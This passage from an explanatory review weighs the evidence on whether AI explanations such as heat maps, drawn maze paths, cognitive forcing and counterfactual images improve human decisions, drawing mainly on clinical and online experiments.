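The count for decisions includes some gains that came from the AI itself rather than its explanations. Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeons' whole improvement as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the AI's grade rather than the heat map. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* avoids this problem by comparing people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. The 2020 experiment found that the predictions tended to help, but it found no specific benefit from the explanations. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers could have credited the whole gain to the explanations.

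Most of the clinical studies were also small, with ten or fewer participants in 33 of the 51 (65%). The largest had 118 participants and is the review's strongest evidence that explanations by example work better than heat maps. But its participants were not medical experts, so it is weak support for using explanations by example with doctors.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low. These add up to 52, so the researchers must have miscounted or counted one study twice. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. Small samples make results imprecise but don't necessarily bias them, so these ratings aren't comparable with Haag's. None of the eight low-risk studies found that heat maps made clinicians more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. In one, with 28 clinicians assessing breast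 cancer, adding more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

The researchers left out the largest experiment of its kind they found, because people rather than software had designed its explanations. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps, alone or with numerical information, didn't reduce their reliance on incorrect AI suggestions.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found only ten studies of clinicians' trust for their earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Explanations raised trust in five, had no effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. The two reviews used different criteria, so the change from five out of ten to 24 out of 33 doesn't show that explanations have improved.

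More trust in an AI is an improvement only if the AI is competent enough to justify it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review, lists 11 of 57 studies as cases where clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied too much on the AI or showed related biases.

### What an average hides

A hospital can't assume that its own heat maps would have an effect between 0.01 and 0.16. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, while the effect in any one setting may be far from it. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. From nine articles, they estimated that explanations added 0.07 to the AI's answer alone, with a confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30. The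 range for a new setting, called a prediction interval, was −0.59 to 0.74. The usual formula is

$$\text{average effect} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, and t is a multiplier of about 2. More experiments make SE smaller but don't make the settings more alike. Schemmer and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.07, so the interval would extend about 0.5 on either side of the average even if SE were zero.

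Their estimate of τ² is itself very uncertain. In Haag's larger pool, about half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce. Removing five extreme results cut that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Perhaps explanations have very little effect in most settings and a large effect, good or bad, in a few. But removing extreme results always makes the rest look more uniform. A hospital would also want to know whether its own case resembled one of the five.

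Results vary partly because people can learn more from an explanation in some tasks than in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments with text. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive writing. But when they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little useful information that they weren't already using. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. A hospital could do the same with its radiologists before buying a heat map tool.

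Overall accuracy also combines the cases the AI gets right with those it gets wrong, so gains in one group can cancel out losses in the other, as nearly happened with text explanations in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Haag's effect of 0.09 therefore can't show whether people got better at rejecting bad advice.

Selective publication could make the averages too favourable. Small experiments with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished, so published small experiments tend to report larger effects than big ones. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it, but the test can't detect whether researchers chose tasks that suit their new methods. In just over half of the publications Müller reviewed, the user study was an addition to a technical innovation. Saliency maps did worse than newer or combined explanations in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them,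 but Müller notes that researchers often design such comparisons to show off the new method.

Haag's average also leaves out most of what people might learn over time, because it excludes experiments that gave explanations only after the task. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises a similar objection to another meta-analysis, which found that people working with AI do no better on average than the better of the two alone. It argues that this pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to human learning. Müller's review supports this concern. It found that one of the most consistent benefits of saliency maps for judging images came from using them as feedback during training. People trained this way were more accurate when tested afterwards.

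## Experiments on what helps people judge an explanation

On average, explanations help people little more than the AI's answer alone, but a few have helped a great deal. Fok and Weld think the helpful ones all let a person verify the answer. For example, a radiologist needs to be able to check for pneumonia with less effort than it takes to read the X-ray from scratch.

### A maze and a face

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze can mean trying many dead ends, but anyone can check a drawn path by following it and making sure it never crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are like this, with solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

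The geneticists who saw saliency maps over photographs of faces had nothing comparable to check. If the AI predicts a syndrome and the map highlights the eyes, a geneticist still has to decide whether these eyes are typical of the syndrome, just as she would without the map. In that experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy about as much with maps as without them.

The same style of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If somebody asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. In a film review, the highlights can cover several lines of praise but leave out the closing verdict that the film was terrible.

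Even the path through the maze doesn't always let people check an answer. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. Diagnosis often resembles this harder question, because a sign of pneumonia is weak evidence for it if heart failure would explain the sign equally well.

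Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people with explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and people did better in all five. People did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence score but no explanation. The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld devised their theory to explain these experiments and decided for themselves which explanations were verifiable. The later result from the circuit board factory fits the theory well, since workers could compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board.

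### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think people often follow wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. They tested this idea on mazes in five studies, with a total of 731 people recruited online.

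Each maze had four possible exits, but people could reach only one of them. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a line to the exit it chose. Whenever the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall. The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a reduction is clear if its interval excludes zero.

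| Change | Maze size | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn path to the answer | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a drawn path to the answer | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a drawn path to the answer | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawing the path instead of writing it out | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawing the path instead of writing it out | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
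| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The drawn path clearly helped only in the largest mazes. In the smallest, people could find the exit almost as easily as check the path. The written version ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took much more work to follow and was no better than no explanation.

People checked more when the bonus was larger, so their carelessness was partly a choice. Someone who blindly follows an AI that is right 80% of the time loses a fifth of the possible bonus, which is 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate. In the last study, 76 people also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. A radiologist has far more at stake than 50 cents, but she also has other patients waiting, so the time it takes to check still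 matters.

In a small exploratory study, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths followed a wrong answer. The researchers could mark the errors only because they knew where the walls were. Doctors are needed to catch diagnostic software's errors because the software can't mark them that reliably itself.

The results don't apply directly to saliency maps, which can help a doctor find a suspicious area but do little to help interpret it.

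### Making people stop and think

If people skip the check because it takes effort, a designer can also make it harder to skip. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, known as cognitive forcing. One group had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, another had to wait 30 seconds to see it, and a third had to click a button to see it.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

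| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing made people much better at catching the AI's errors, and the three designs didn't differ significantly. But people who had no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with forcing also rejected more good advice, which mostly cancelled out the gain. When the AI was right, by these figures, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its explanation at once and about 67% of the time with forcing.

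People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. The 30-second wait would be a serious burden for a radiologist who reads dozens of X-rays in a shift. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

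The explanations in this experiment were unusually easy to check. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise an ingredient, and the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that, say, rice was missing from the list. A radiologist who is made to look at a heat map for 30 seconds still has nothing similar to compare it with.

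Physicians who decide first can still benefit from an AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and each then corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. They also changed some correct diagnoses to wrong ones. We can't tell from the correction rate alone whether deciding first helped, because good advice would have prevented some of these errors even if the specialists had seen it first.

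### Arguments for and against

Fok and Weld describe systems that present evidence for and against several options without recommending one. For a cloudy lung, such a system might list the signs for and against both pneumonia and heart failure, so the doctor has no single answer to accept. Fok and Weld expect these systems to require more mental effort, slow decisions and reduce satisfaction, as cognitive forcing usually does.

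The evidence that showing explanations for both labels helps people is weak so far. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Some saw an explanation only for the label the AI predicted, and others saw explanations for both labels. Compared with no explanation, showing both made no difference to accuracy on book reviews and lowered it by 2 percentage points on beer reviews (95% interval 1 to 3). This is a poor test of the idea, because most people can judge a review by reading it and so have little to gain from an explanation.

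Listing several options with reasons is not enough either. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' experiment, radiologists usually followed the first of GPT-4's five diagnoses even when it and its justification were wrong. The justifications supported the diagnoses, and a list of the signs against each one might have made the radiologists more critical. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same findings, presented to one group as support for the AI's diagnosis and to the other as evidence for and against it. The AI would need to be wrong in many of the cases.

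### Training and practice

A hospital could instead train its staff in what saliency maps can and can't show, for instance that an unmarked area may still have affected the score. This may not be enough. According to Buçinca and colleagues, research on diagnostic errors suggests that measures that make doctors think at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching them about common errors beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues' warning about spurious features, a very brief form of training, did not lower the ratings that people with SmoothGrad maps gave a faulty model.

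Practice with feedback might work better than instruction. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice mazes, including some the AI got wrong, and told them after each one whether they had been right. They added the practice because people in early trials behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. Because everyone practised, the studies don't measure how much it helped. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, most people still couldn't state the AI's rule after 20 rounds of feedback, even with fully correct heat maps.

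A hospital would mainly need staff time for the training, and it would have to assemble cases with confirmed diagnoses. It could measure the benefit by training half of its radiologists first and comparing how many of the AI's errors each half catches.

### Changing the image instead of highlighting it

Experts can also judge a model before anyone relies on it, using explanations more informative than a heat map. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this for five AI models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from publicly available smartphone apps. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

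Their method uses counterfactual images, which are realistic alterations of a photograph that change the model's answer. The work went as follows:

1. The machine learning researchers trained image generators, one for each model and each of two image collections. From one photograph, a generator produced one version that the model scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant.
2. They trained the generators to change only what affected the model's score, and discarded pairs that failed to produce the intended answers. Dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws.
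3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the model considered malignant. They said which version looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they noticed in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and which answer it went with, over thousands of images.

The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. Some models also responded to irregular pigment patterns or the number of colours in the lesion. But the surrounding skin influenced all the models too. Hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint across the image changed the answers of some or all of the models, though not always in the same direction. In ordinary photographs, as opposed to images taken through a dermatologist's magnifier, darker surrounding skin was the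 second most common difference and was consistently associated with a malignant answer.

The researchers then tested the pink tint separately, since software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the models again. Making the images pinker moved one model's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The lighting or the camera could therefore change a patient's result.

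A saliency map probably wouldn't have revealed most of this, because it can't single out a tint that covers the whole image or show which property of a lesion mattered. A changed image shows both the property and its effect on the score. It can also distinguish the two alarm rules that produced identical attributions earlier, because using a generator to erase one of the two findings stops the alarm under AND but not under OR.

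Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, had already argued that altered images give users a completely different kind of information from highlights, and that they suit medicine because medical images often differ in texture and structure. Changing pixels at random can take millions of runs to find an effect. The method improves on this because its generator searches for realistic changes that matter. It also didn't require the dermatologists to know what they were looking for.

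The audit can reveal only differences that people can see and describe. The generators often changed several things at once, and apart from colour, the researchers had no reliable way to change one property alone. They could not tell, for example, whether the darker surrounding skin represented skin tone or poor lighting, although either would be a serious problem. How often a difference appeared also depended partly on the generator and on what the dermatologists tended to notice, so frequency is only a rough measure of a difference's importance.

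A counterfactual needs more than realism to be trustworthy. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes software that adds signs of disease to an image of a healthy retina while keeping the patient's blood vessels. Experts found the results realistic, but this is a judgement of plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from running the model on the altered image.

An audit like this requires access to the model, a lot of computing and many hours of specialists' time, so nobody would do it for a single patient. It is better suited to the committee that buys the software or to the developer. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents it as a chance for developers to correct faults. The study didn't test whether developers corrected them, or whether knowing about them helped doctors.

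### How much an explanation could be worth

Experiments usually report how much an explanation changed people's accuracy, but a gain of 2 points is disappointing if 20 were possible and excellent if only 3 were. Rates of reliance also don't show how accurate people's final answers are. Fok and Weld imagine two people who always recognise when an AI's answer is right, but the AI is right only 10% of the time. When the AI is wrong, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their final accuracies are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, although both rely on the AI perfectly.

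*Explanations are a Means to an End* sets out a way to calculate what was possible, using decision theory. It imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the disease and always picks the best action. The value of some information V is how much better this person does with it than without it:

$$\text{value}(V) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

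Here s is the true state (ill or not), a is the action, u is the payoff and v is what the person sees for one patient. The last term is the best anyone can do by taking the same action for every patient.

Suppose a doctor has to decide which of 100 patients to biopsy, and 40 of the 100 have the disease. As in the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient alone scores a fixed amount, here 0.5. The other numbers are invented.

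| Who decides | Biopsies that find disease | Needless biopsies | No biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at the scans | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Doctor with the AI's answer | 28 | 22 | 50 | 0.53 |
| Doctor with answer and explanation | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0.60 |

The scans are worth 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 to the ideal decision-maker. The doctor already gets 0.03 of that, so an explanation could add at most 0.07, and this one adds 0.02. A researcher who saw only the 0.02 might blame the explanation method or the doctor without knowing that another 0.05 was possible. If the doctor had started at 0.59, no explanation could have added more than 0.01, and the researcher could have skipped the experiment.

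The ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from the explanation. Software computes a heat map from the image and the model's output, so someone who could extract all the information in those would already know everything the map shows. An explanation can therefore help only by making that information easier for an imperfect reader to use.

The paper also disagrees with Fok and Weld here, arguing that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify the answer if it prompts people to make better use of what they know. For example, a note that the model is unreliable on images from a portable scanner doesn't show whether a patient has pneumonia, but it could prompt a radiologist to look at the X-ray again. This argument seems right, but it doesn't make heat maps any easier to check.

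### How far people fall short

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have got from all the available information. People's own judgements contained about 15%, and their judgements after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the AI.

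Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than an explanation's content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* also reanalyses an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two intervals overlap a good deal. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

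Guo and colleagues used the theory to design a better explanation. They first collected people's unaided guesses of house prices, then calculated which features gave the AI information that those guesses lacked. Their display shows ordinary SHAP values and highlights these features. They tested it on 421 new participants, who guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's help.

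| Explanation shown with the AI's prediction | Reduction in average error, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with highlights of what people miss | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

SHAP alone added nothing to the prediction, consistent with most of the pooled evidence. The highlights added about one point. With a second AI that was equally accurate but used only features people already understood, the highlights didn't help, and the reduction was 5.31 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that what matters is how much the AI and the person know together, rather than how good the AI is alone.

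The researchers designed the experiment to favour their method. They labelled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret information that the AI could use. They call the work a proof of concept and accept that SHAP's underlying problems remain. To try the same approach with radiologists, a developer would need a record of the radiologists' unaided readings. The developer would also need a way to name what radiologists miss in an image, because the features are pixels rather than named items such as garages and fireplaces.
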